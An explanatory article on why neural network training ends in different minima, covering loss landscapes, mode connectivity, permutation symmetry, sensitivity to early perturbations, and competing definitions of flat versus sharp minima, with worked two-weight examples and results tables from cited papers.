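# Why neural network training settles in different minima, and what this means for generalisation and for exact copying

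## Training a network as a search over a loss landscape

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The setting of the weights determines, for example, whether the network turns photographs into correct labels or nonsense. Training is the search for a good setting. A computer starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time to lower the training loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired outputs on a fixed set of examples. Every setting of the weights has a loss, so one can picture the loss as the height of a surface over the space of all settings, which researchers call the loss landscape. A network with a million weights has a landscape over a million dimensions, where intuitions about hills and valleys sometimes fail, but researchers still rely on the picture.

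The loss landscape of a typical network has a vast number of low points, and two runs that start from different random weights generally stop at different ones. This often doesn't matter, because both networks predict about equally well on new examples. But some uses require more than similar performance, and why the networks predict well at all is harder to explain than it seems.

### Loss, slope and curvature

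Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four ingredients of a training run: the architecture (how the network wires simple operations together), the data, the task (what the loss measures), and the learning rule, which includes how the random starting weights are drawn. An experimenter can inspect all four and record every weight at every step. They argue that training is hard to understand because the four interact in complex ways.

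Write θ for the whole list of weights and f(x; θ) for the network's output on an input x. With n training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), the training loss is

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ),

where ℓ scores a single output, for instance by half its squared distance from the desired one. The gradient ∇L(θ) is the slope of the surface. It has one entry per weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight grows. Gradient descent steps directly downhill:

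θ ← θ − η∇L(θ).

The number η, the learning rate, scales the step.

Computing the gradient over all n examples at every step takes a lot of computation, so people use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates it from a small random batch of B examples. In the lecture slides *Implicit Bias/Regularization I*, Wu (2025) writes the SGD step as a gradient descent step plus noise. The noise averages to zero and shrinks as 1/√B when the batch grows. It comes from differences between the gradients of individual examples, so its size and direction vary across the landscape. The random seed, a number that starts the computer's random number generator, fixes both the starting weights and the order of the batches, so changing the seed alone is enough to send a run to a different place on the landscape.

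Slope describes the landscape only to a first approximation. For a small change δ in the weights,

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H, the Hessian, is the table of all second derivatives of the loss. It describes curvature: its eigenvalues give the bend of the surface along a set of perpendicular directions. At a minimum the gradient is zero and no eigenvalue is negative. A point with zero gradient and eigenvalues of both signs is a saddle, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

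For older methods such as linear regression, the landscape is convex, like a single bowl, and gradient descent reaches the bottom. Stacking layers makes the landscape non-convex, but SGD mostly avoids getting stuck in poor local minima, contrary to classical expectations. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) gives the usual explanation that in high dimensions bad minima seem to be rare and saddle points common, and that noise helps SGD escape the saddle points. It also reports the conjecture that minima join into large connected regions in networks with far more weights than examples. Good behaviour has been proved for some such networks, and training often succeeds even when the conditions of those proofs don't hold.

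### A network with two weights

Much of this fits into a network small enough to work out by hand. Take f(x) = abx, with two weights a and b, and train it on one example: input 1, desired output 1. Half the squared error is

L = ½(ab − 1)².

The output is a straight line in x, but the loss is not a simple bowl, because the weights multiply each other. In *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) study the same problem with vectors in place of a and b, and describe it as regression with a two-layer linear network.

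The gradient has entries (ab − 1)b and (ab − 1)a. Both vanish when ab = 1, and otherwise only at a = b = 0. At the origin the loss is ½ and the Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the origin is a saddle point. Moving away from it, the loss falls along the line a = b and rises along a = −b. The minima therefore all have loss zero and form the hyperbola ab = 1, which has one branch where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. It includes the points (1, 1), (2, ½) and (−1, −1). At every point on this curve the network computes f(x) = x for all inputs, not only the training input, because the weights affect the output only through their product.

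Where gradient descent stops on the curve depends on where it starts. With learning rate 0.1, a run from (0.5, 0.5) moves along the diagonal to (1, 1). A run from (2, 0.1) starts with an error of −0.8, so its first step adds 0.008 to a and 0.16 to b, and it stops near (2.05, 0.49). The training loss is the same at both end points, though the surface rises more steeply around the second. Chen and Bruna (2022), in *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates*, say that one has to ask which minimum gradient descent converges to, as well as whether it converges to one.

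The curve in the two-weight example generalises to more weights. *Convergence Rates for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2025) shows that, for a product of any number of weights, the settings that give a particular non-zero product form a smooth surface. Practical networks have the same freedom wherever they use the ReLU, a unit that passes on positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise. Wu points out that multiplying the weights going into such a unit by any positive number and dividing the weight coming out by the same number leaves the function unchanged. Some minima therefore have different weights but compute the same function. Unlike the two-weight example, a large network also has minima that fit the training data equally well but compute different functions.

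### Networks that fit random labels

A network interpolates its training data when it fits every example, with training loss or error at or near zero. It is overparameterised when it has more weights than it needs to do this. The simplest case is a linear model with more weights than examples. Fitting the data then means solving a system with fewer equations than unknowns, which has infinitely many solutions. These solutions give the same outputs on the training inputs but can give different outputs on other inputs.

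Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can produce any desired outputs for any n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The construction projects the inputs onto a line so that they fall at n different points. It gives each point its own ReLU unit, with a threshold just below that point, so that the unit is zero on all earlier points. The output weights can then be set in order, with the first making the first example right, the second correcting the second example without changing the first, and so on. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, the formula gives about 102,000 weights at the image size they used. The networks they trained on it had more than a million.

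A proof that such weights exist leaves open whether SGD would ever find them. So they replaced the training labels with random ones and trained standard networks on the result. They left the learning rates and other settings as they were. On CIFAR-10, with explicit regularisers (additions to training meant to prevent overfitting) switched off, the results were these:

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
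|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy. Training on random labels took longer than training on true ones, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images whose pixels were pure noise. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network trained on random labels reached 95.20% accuracy on the training images. Its accuracy on the test images was 0.11%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. When trained on true labels without regularisers, the same network reached 59.80% on the test images.

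Regularisation did not explain the difference between the two outcomes. With dropout and weight decay switched on, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels. The one exception was AlexNet on CIFAR-10, which failed to converge on random labels under weight decay. When Zhang and colleagues randomised a growing share of the labels, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly, while test error rose steadily towards 90%. The networks evidently learned whatever regularity remained and memorised the rest.

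### Why low training loss explains so little

Generalisation means performance on new examples from the same distribution as the training data. Low training loss alone does not explain it, even when the training set has 50,000 examples. The networks trained on true and random labels had the same architecture, optimiser, settings and final training accuracy, but test accuracy was 86% with the true labels and 10% with the random ones. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) write in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?* that training performance alone may reveal "nothing at all" about test performance.

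The table also shows that perfect training accuracy on the true labels does not guarantee high test accuracy. All four networks reached 100% in training, but their test accuracy ranged from about 50% to 86%.

Classical learning theory lets us infer test error from training error if the set of functions a learner might return is limited enough. One measure of this is Rademacher complexity, which is how well, on average, the best-fitting function in the set matches random labels. If a network can fit any random labels, its Rademacher complexity is at its maximum, and the theory gives no useful guarantee about test error. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why counting only the functions SGD reaches, rather than all those the architecture can express, does not restore the guarantee. If the set SGD reaches were small in the relevant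 sense, SGD would have failed to fit the random labels, and training error would have been high.

How much theory this overturned is a matter of dispute. A retrospective on the Alignment Forum, *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, credits the result with ending the optimism of the time, while limiting its reach to complexity measures that ignore the data. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, denies that generalisation ever needed rethinking. A polynomial of degree 150, with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term, can also fit pure noise and still follow simple data sensibly. Wilson adds that older theory covers such cases. Give every possible function h a share P(h) of belief before seeing any data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

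test error ≤ training error + √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n],

where test error means the expected error on new examples. If P(h) is large for functions that a short computer file can describe, a network that compresses well gets a useful guarantee and one stuffed with random labels does not. Wilson cites a bound of this family that caps the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights at 16.6%, with 95% confidence.

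This is a good answer to the charge that no theory can tell the two conditions apart. But the inequality holds for any P fixed in advance, including one that favours long and ugly descriptions, so it is not by itself a reason to prefer simplicity. It gives a guarantee for a trained network once somebody has checked that the network compresses, but it does not explain the more interesting question of why SGD on real photographs should end at a compressible function. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger bias towards such functions. Both camps accept that many functions fit the data and that something other than fit selects among them.

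Large language models are a partial exception. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used the random-data test to measure storage and found that GPT-type models store about 3.6 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per weight for small transformers fitted to random labels, so the figure depends on the set-up. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). If the higher figure holds at that size, the model has room for roughly one bit per 500 tokens and cannot have memorised its data. For such a model, a low training loss is evidence that it has found regularities. The puzzle is greatest for networks that are large relative to their data.

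### Predicting well and agreeing exactly

Suppose each input has two features, x₁ and x₂, and the desired output is x₁. The two features are equal in all of the few dozen training examples, but they differ in one of every thousand cases in the wider population. A linear network w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ fits the training data exactly whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1, so the training loss is zero everywhere on that line. Every solution on the line is exactly right on 999 out of 1,000 new inputs, and almost any of them is good enough for prediction. But only w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0 reproduces the function x₁ itself, and the training loss does not distinguish it from the others.

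Most work on generalisation concerns the first aim, which many different functions can satisfy. The second aim arises whenever the target is one particular function, as when a student network is trained to match the outputs of a teacher network. Fidelity is how closely the student matches those outputs, whether or not they are correct.

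## What a basin is and how a training run ends in one

A training run usually ends in a basin, a region of parameter space where the loss is lower than in the surrounding area. Researchers use the word "basin" for three different things, which makes some of their results seem to conflict.

### Three uses of one word

A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which training ends in the same place. It depends on the training algorithm as well as the loss landscape, and it can include points where the loss is very high.

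A basin, in the plain sense, is a connected region of low loss. Two settings of the weights are in the same basin if a path, straight or curved, connects them without the loss rising above a chosen threshold.

The strictest use requires the path to be straight. Two networks are linearly connected if the loss stays low all along the line between them. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, reserve "loss basin" for regions of this kind. They measure how far two networks θ_A and θ_B are from being linearly connected by the barrier between them:

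barrier = max over 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 of { L((1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B) − [(1 − α)L(θ_A) + αL(θ_B)] }.

Each point on the line is a network whose weights are a mixture of the two end networks' weights. The barrier is the largest amount by which such a network's loss exceeds the same mixture of the two end losses.

All three uses differ in the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)², whose minima form the two branches of the curve ab = 1. The points (4, ¼) and (¼, 4) are on the same branch, so they share a basin. But the straight line between them passes through (2.125, 2.125), where the loss is 6.18, so they are not linearly connected. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function but are in different basins, because every path between them crosses a = 0, where the loss is ½.

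Gradient descent with small enough steps reaches the positive branch from any point where a + b > 0, so this region is the branch's basin of attraction. It includes (3, −2), where the loss is 24.5. Larger steps can change the outcome even though the loss landscape is the same. From (4, 4), a learning rate of 0.01 leads to (1, 1), but with 0.1 the first step overshoots to (−2, −2) and the run ends at (−1, −1).

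### Saddle points

On its way down, a run can come close to saddle points. In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) explain why saddle points should far outnumber minima when there are many weights. For a point to be a minimum, the surface has to curve upwards in every direction around it. If the curvature in each of N directions were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, all N would be positive with probability 1/2ᴺ, which is about 10⁻³⁰ for 100 weights.

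Real curvatures are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. Dauphin and colleagues rely on a more careful result from statistical physics about random surfaces. The higher a zero-gradient point lies on such a surface, the larger the share of directions that curve downwards from it. Minima far above the lowest level are therefore exponentially rare, and nearly all zero-gradient points at that height are saddles.

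Theory predicts that on a random surface with many dimensions, zero-gradient points with higher error have more downward directions. The loss of a neural network is not a random surface, so "Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization" tested the prediction on a small network with one hidden layer, trained on reduced-resolution versions of CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The search for points with zero gradient used Newton's method, which rescales each step by the curvature and so heads towards saddles. The points with higher error had more downward directions, as predicted. Many eigenvalues of the Hessian, which measure curvature, were also close to zero, which means that the saddles sit on plateaus. Gradient descent moves away from a saddle at a speed proportional to the curvature, so a run on a plateau can look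 as if it has reached a minimum.

This is decent evidence about typical cases, though it comes from very small networks. It doesn't rule out spurious minima, which do trap training in some problems where the network has to recover a known target.

### Curved paths between minima

If bad minima are rare, most runs should reach low loss, but the low points they reach could still be isolated from one another. They seemed to be, because the loss is usually high on the straight line between two trained networks.

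In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained two networks from different random weights and connected them by a path with a single bend. The bend is a full setting of the weights, so they could train it. They picked a random point on the path, computed the gradient of the loss there, moved the bend to reduce that loss, and repeated. For VGG-16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, test error on the straight line between the two networks rose to 90%, which is no better than guessing. Along the bent paths, training loss and test error stayed almost constant for a range of architectures. This is called mode connectivity, where a "mode" is a minimum that training has found.

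Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, found the same thing independently. Their method comes from chemistry. It stretches a chain of points between two minima and lets each point slide downhill at right angles to the chain. They connected ten minima for each architecture, with results such as these:

| Network and data | Training loss at minima | Highest training loss on path | Test error at minima | Highest test error on path |
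|---|---|---|---|---|
| One convolutional layer, 12 channels, CIFAR-10 | 0.5428 | 0.6381 | 21.4% | 23.6% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.0162 | 0.0324 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| DenseNet-40-12, CIFAR-10 | 0.0008 | 0.0046 | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.0428 | 0.2978 | 30.3% | 32.4% |

For comparison, an untrained network has a loss of about 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes. The path figures are upper bounds, since a better search might find a path with lower loss. Benton, Maddox and colleagues later found multi-dimensional regions of low loss that connect many independently trained networks (*Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, 2021).

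Networks that share a basin in this sense can still compute different functions. In the ResNets and DenseNets that Draxler and colleagues compared, the sets of misclassified images at two minima overlapped by at most 70%. Garipov and colleagues moved less than halfway along a path and found a network that differed enough from the starting one that averaging the two networks' predictions helped as much as averaging those of two independent networks.

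Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*, trained thousands of networks and found barriers even on curved paths when the networks were small or the training labels were poor. Researchers have not settled why larger networks connect so well. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, writes that mode connectivity "defies explanation entirely", but proposes an explanation based on how the weight matrices change during training.

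### Permutation symmetry

One reason a straight line between two minima can pass through higher loss is that the hidden units in a layer have no natural order. If two units swap places along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network's output stays the same for every input. A layer with h hidden units therefore has h! equivalent arrangements, so a layer of 4 units has 24 settings of the weights that compute the same function. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives the number for a network with three layers of 512 units as 10³⁴⁹⁸.

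Swapping two units in a network doesn't change the function it computes. But halfway along the straight line between the original weights and the swapped ones, both units have the average of their old weights, so they compute the same blurred feature instead of two different ones. The loss there can be high.

Draxler and colleagues use a small example to suggest why wider networks have better-connected minima. A network with two hidden units computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Every path from this network to the version with its hidden units swapped gets at least one case wrong along the way. Adding a spare third unit makes possible a path along which the loss never rises. While the spare unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can change to match the second unit's without affecting the output. The second unit's outgoing weight can then be shifted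 to the spare. The second unit can now replace the first in the same way, and the first can then replace the spare.

*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves a result of this kind for linear networks, which have no non-linear units, when their weight matrices are invertible. The minima of such a network can form separate pieces, like the two branches of the curve ab = 1. If each hidden layer has at least two units, then for any two minima, the units of one can be reordered so that a zero-loss path connects it to the other. The result doesn't cover the two-weight network because its single hidden unit can't be reordered.

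In 2021, Rahim Entezari and colleagues made the bolder conjecture that the units of most solutions found by SGD can be reordered so that no barrier remains on the straight lines between the solutions. Ainsworth and colleagues tested this, and their fastest method looks for the order of network B's units that makes its weights most similar to network A's. Finding the best order for all layers at once is computationally intractable, so the method solves one layer at a time with the others fixed and repeats until nothing changes, which takes seconds to minutes.

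"Git Re-Basin" reports that reordering the hidden units removed the loss barrier between two independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, reordering lowered the barrier but did not remove it. The paper also constructs low-loss solutions that no reordering can linearly connect. SGD does not normally find such solutions, so the success of reordering must depend partly on the training method and not only on the architecture.

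*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that the evidence for a single basin containing all SGD solutions mostly concerns pairs of networks. For each pair there is a reordering that works, but a network may need a different one for each partner. A single basin would require one reordering of each network that works with all the others.

### Transformers and language models

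Reordering alone works less well for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, because they have other symmetries. Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the input, uses certain pairs of weight matrices only through their product. Multiplying one matrix by any invertible matrix and the other by its inverse leaves that product unchanged, much like doubling a and halving b in the two-weight network. Rotating the vector that carries information from layer to layer also leaves the transformer's output unchanged, as long as every layer that uses the vector is adjusted to match.

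Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, took these symmetries into account. Their best method trains the alignment itself, adjusting it to lower the loss near the midpoint of the line while leaving the function of each end network unchanged. They measured these barriers in test loss:

| Alignment | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2, BookCorpus |
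|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Trained, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Trained, with rotations | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The GPT-2 model had only six layers, and the remaining barrier is not trivial. A 0.41 rise in this loss means the mixed network gives the correct next token a probability about a third lower, on a geometric average, than the end networks do. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) reviews this work and likewise finds that vision models seem easier to align than language models.

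The same review reports, however, that very wide networks tend to be linearly connected without any alignment. The proposed reason is that the mixed network behaves increasingly like an ensemble of the two originals. If that is right, a zero barrier between very wide networks is weak evidence that training found the same solution twice.

For large language models, most of the relevant evidence comes from fine-tuning, where the runs share a pre-trained starting point.

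### When the outcome becomes fixed

Where a run ends depends on more than its initial weights. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different data order and different random alterations to the images. They counted the two trained copies as linearly connected if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points along the straight line between their weights.

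When Frankle and colleagues copied networks at the very start of training, only the copies of a small MNIST network stayed connected. For the other networks, the error along the line between the two copies rose to the level of guessing, even though both had started from identical weights. Copies made later did stay connected, from 3% of the way through training for ResNet-20 and 1.5% for VGG-16, both on CIFAR-10, and from 20% for ResNet-50 and 16% for Inception-v3 on ImageNet. Because later copies also have less time to drift apart, Frankle and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 tests with a full-length run for every copy and got the same result.

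Kwok and colleagues tested whether the different data orders were necessary. They gave both copies the same data in the same order and changed the weights of one copy slightly, once. Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier by the end. The same small changes had much less effect when made only 0.5% of the way through training. When the change was made halfway through, a barrier appeared only if the change was about 10% of the size of the initial weights. Almost any early disturbance, including a different data order, can therefore push two runs apart.

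The learning rate early in training also affects how sensitive a run is to changes. Training often begins with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually from a low value. A warm-up ten times longer made the runs less sensitive, as did larger batches and a wider, shallower network. Weight decay and Adam, a popular optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately, made them more sensitive. Even a long warm-up combined with the wider network did not remove the barriers caused by changes at the very start.

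Reordering the units did not reduce these barriers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that SGD solutions differ mainly in the order of their units. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the two copies probably learned different functions, though they cannot rule out that a better search would find an order that reduces the barriers. Network width may explain some of the conflict with *Git Re-Basin*, since reordering tends to work better in wide networks.

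Fine-tuning is generally much more stable, because pre-trained weights are already past the sensitive period. But more pre-training did not always help. With BERT, an older language model, the checkpoint with the most pre-training gave the largest barriers on two of the five tasks. OLMo, an open language model, also became less stable with longer pre-training when Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned it on mathematics problems. Distance in weight space is also a poor predictor of whether two networks are linearly connected. Kwok and colleagues cite work in which a student that started very close to a random teacher moved far from it but stayed linearly connected to it.

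### How finely the starting points are mixed

In *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, Ly and Gong (2025) argue that setting the starting weights more precisely often fails to make training predictable because of the shape of the basins of attraction.

Ly and Gong began with a network of four weights and two hidden units, trained on eight data points at a high learning rate. Training from random weights had three main outcomes: the two units became identical, they became mirror images of each other, or the weights grew without limit. A map of which starting points led to which outcome showed new detail at every magnification. They argue that the basins are riddled, meaning that some fraction of any neighbourhood around a starting point, however small, leads to a different outcome.

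To measure this, they took pairs of starting points at most ε apart and recorded the fraction f(ε) that ended differently. For small ε,

f(ε) ∝ ε^φ.

If the boundary between two basins of attraction is smooth, φ is 1 and halving ε halves the fraction. The measured φ was 0.080, so ε has to be nearly 6,000 times smaller to halve the fraction.

They then trained about 500,000 larger networks. Their main example was a 12-layer VGG network on MNIST with half of the labels corrupted. In a grid of 255 × 255 starting points they counted 1,772 destinations, distinguished by which units in the last hidden layer had shrunk to nothing. φ was 0.000 ± 0.002 across ten orders of magnitude, even on hardware that repeats every calculation exactly. Changing the last stored bit of the weights sent about 48% of pairs to different destinations.

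No finite experiment can show that this structure continues at every scale, and Ly and Gong say only that their results for larger networks are consistent with riddling. They also define destinations by patterns of dead units, and two such patterns need not have a barrier between them. The effect on behaviour was smaller than one might expect from the 48% figure, since networks from neighbouring starting points disagreed on about 2.9% of inputs. But this disagreement also stopped falling as the starting points got closer. Lower learning rates made the outcome reproducible but worsened training performance in most of the set-ups they tested.

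### Different optimisers, different regions

The optimiser also affects where runs end. In *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, Yu and Morozov (2026) compared SGD with L-BFGS, a method that uses the whole training set at each step and estimates curvature to choose its direction. They trained four small networks on MNIST from 75 random starts with each optimiser and kept the 48 solutions with the lowest training loss. Then they searched for curved paths of low loss between 300 random pairs of solutions within each group.

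L-BFGS reached lower training loss than SGD, but its solutions were more spread out in weight space and, in three of the four networks, had higher barriers between them. The exception was an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. The L-BFGS barriers were higher even when Yu and Morozov stopped both optimisers at their best test loss, where the two performed about equally well.

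The two optimisers differ in noise, step size and use of curvature, so the comparison does not isolate a cause. Yu and Morozov searched for paths only between solutions from the same optimiser, so an SGD solution and an L-BFGS solution might still share a basin. Garipov and colleagues mention later work that found low-loss curves between networks trained with different optimisers and batch sizes.

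Yu and Morozov interpret the lower barriers as a sign that SGD finds flatter minima. Supporting that inference requires measuring the curvature at the minima separately. When Yang and colleagues varied network width and batch size, they found both sharp and flat minima in well-connected landscapes, and both in poorly connected ones.

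## What it means for a minimum to be flat

A minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from it, and sharp if the loss rises quickly. People hope that flat minima generalise better because new examples give a slightly different loss surface from the training examples, and a small shift in the surface should change the loss less in a wide valley than in a narrow one. But the weights can move in millions of directions, and the loss can rise faster in some than in others, so there are several ways to define flatness.

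### Four measures

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) set out the definitions in common use. For a minimum θ with Hessian H, they are:

- The largest eigenvalue of H, which is the curvature in the steepest direction. "Sharpness" without qualification means this.
- The trace of H, which is the sum of all its eigenvalues. If independent random noise with standard deviation σ disturbs every weight, the loss rises on average by about σ²/2 times the trace.
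- The worst loss increase within a radius r, which is the maximum of L(θ + δ) − L(θ) over all changes δ of length at most r. For small r this is about r²/2 times the largest eigenvalue.
- The volume of the connected region around θ where the loss stays below L(θ) + ε. A larger volume means a flatter minimum.

These measures can disagree even about simple bowls with two weights:

| Eigenvalues | Trace | Worst increase within radius 0.1 | Area where the loss rises by less than 0.01 |
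|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0.1 | 10.1 | 0.05 | 0.063 |
| 6 and 6 | 12 | 0.03 | 0.010 |
| 4 and 4 | 8 | 0.02 | 0.016 |

The bowl in the top row is long and narrow. It is the sharpest of the three by largest eigenvalue, the second sharpest by trace, and the flattest by area.

### The rescaling objection

In the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)², minima that compute the same function can differ greatly in sharpness. At a minimum, where ab = 1, the second derivatives are b² for a and a² for b, and the mixed derivative is 1. The Hessian therefore has eigenvalues a² + b² and 0, and the zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve of minima. The sharpness, which is the larger eigenvalue, is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), although both points compute f(x) = x. Within a radius of 0.1, the loss rises by at most 0.011 around (1, 1) but by up to 0.50 around (10, 0.1), where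 a step of that length can reduce the small weight to zero.

Dinh and colleagues proved that ReLU networks have this problem in general. Multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α leaves the function unchanged, but it divides the second derivatives for the first layer by α² and multiplies those for the next layer by α². So for any minimum with a non-zero Hessian, there are arbitrarily sharp minima that compute the same function. The trace grows too, since at a minimum it is at least as large as the largest eigenvalue. In deeper networks, rescaling can raise many eigenvalues at once.

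Volume fails for a different reason. It is infinite at every minimum of such a network, unless a whole layer is zero, so it can't be used to rank them. In the two-weight network, for example, the low-loss region is a strip along the curve ab = 1. The strip narrows as it extends outward, but too slowly for its area to be finite.

The objection shows that sharpness depends on a network's parameters as well as the function they compute. Sharpness could still be informative at the points training reaches, because gradient descent with a given learning rate cannot stay at a minimum that is too sharp. When *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) rescaled a network during training, the network's sharpness spiked and SGD left the minimum, but training soon settled on nearly the same function as before.

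Some theoretical guarantees also combine sharpness with the size of the weights. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) points out that simple rescalings that lower one often raise the other, which makes the combination harder to manipulate. But rescaling can still change the combination. In the two-weight network, sharpness and the squared length of the weight vector both equal a² + b², so the combination, like sharpness alone, differs between (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

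### Adaptive sharpness

An obvious repair is to measure changes relative to the size of the weights. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, define adaptive sharpness as the maximum of L(θ + δ) − L(θ) over all δ for which

‖(δ₁/|θ₁|, …, δ_N/|θ_N|)‖ ≤ ρ.

In one version of adaptive sharpness, every weight may change by up to the same percentage. Raising both weights by 10% takes ab from 1 to 1.21 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), so the loss rises by 0.022 at each point. Kwon and colleagues proved that adaptive sharpness stays the same under any rescaling of the weights that leaves the loss unchanged. Biases, the constants added to a unit's input, need separate treatment.

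*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) points out that adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of a classifier's outputs. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, falls as the network becomes more confident in correct answers. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its outputs moves both the loss and adaptive sharpness towards zero without changing any classification. Normalising the outputs before computing the loss removes this dependence.

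Rotations are harder to deal with than rescaling because they can change adaptive sharpness without changing the function. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) notes that attention scores in a transformer stay the same if the query and key weight matrices rotate together. A rotation mixes weights instead of rescaling each one, so it can turn the pair (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71). A percentage limit on how far each weight can move holds the second weight at zero before the rotation but lets it move afterwards.

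Invariance also doesn't determine whether to use the average or the worst case. Andriushchenko and colleagues study networks with output Σ uᵢvᵢxᵢ, which is the two-weight network repeated for each input feature. Let βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. Under simplifying assumptions, and with a suitable scaling of the perturbations, average-case adaptive sharpness is the sum of the |βᵢ| and worst-case adaptive sharpness is the largest |βᵢ|. The coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) give 1 for both measures, whereas (½, ½, ½, ½) give an average-case sharpness of 2 and a worst-case sharpness of ½. Solutions with concentrated coefficients therefore look flatter by the average-case measure, while those with spread-out coefficients look flatter by the worst-case measure. Among 200 such networks trained on one problem, the two measures could even rank solutions in opposite orders.

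### Relative flatness and its proxy

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, look at a single layer. Let φ be the features entering the layer, w its weight matrix and A any small matrix. Then

w(φ + Aφ) = (w + wA)φ,

so disturbing the features by Aφ has the same effect as disturbing the weights by wA. This connects flatness to something that matters for prediction, namely how well the network copes with small changes in its features. They define relative flatness as

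κ = Σ_{s,s′} (w_s · w_{s′}) Tr(H_{s,s′}),

where w_s is the row of weights for output unit s of the layer and H_{s,s′} holds the second derivatives for rows s and s′. Despite the name, a lower κ means a flatter minimum. If b is the chosen layer in the two-weight network, κ = b²a² = 1 at every minimum.

Relative flatness is invariant to rescaling whole layers or individual units, except units that feed the chosen layer. Petzka and colleagues remove this exception by first standardising the features. But relative flatness describes only one layer, and its connection to generalisation holds only if small changes in the features leave the correct label unchanged.

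Later work replaced κ for the last layer of a classifier with an upper bound that is easier to compute:

B = ‖W‖² ‖h‖² (1 − ‖p‖²),

where W is the last layer's weight matrix, h the features entering it and p the predicted probabilities. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, shows that B depends on more than the network's predictions. The probabilities depend only on differences between class scores, so adding the same vector to every row of W changes no prediction. It also leaves κ unchanged, but it can make B as large as one likes. Even the common convention of setting one class's weights to zero doubles B on average, compared with subtracting the mean row from every row.

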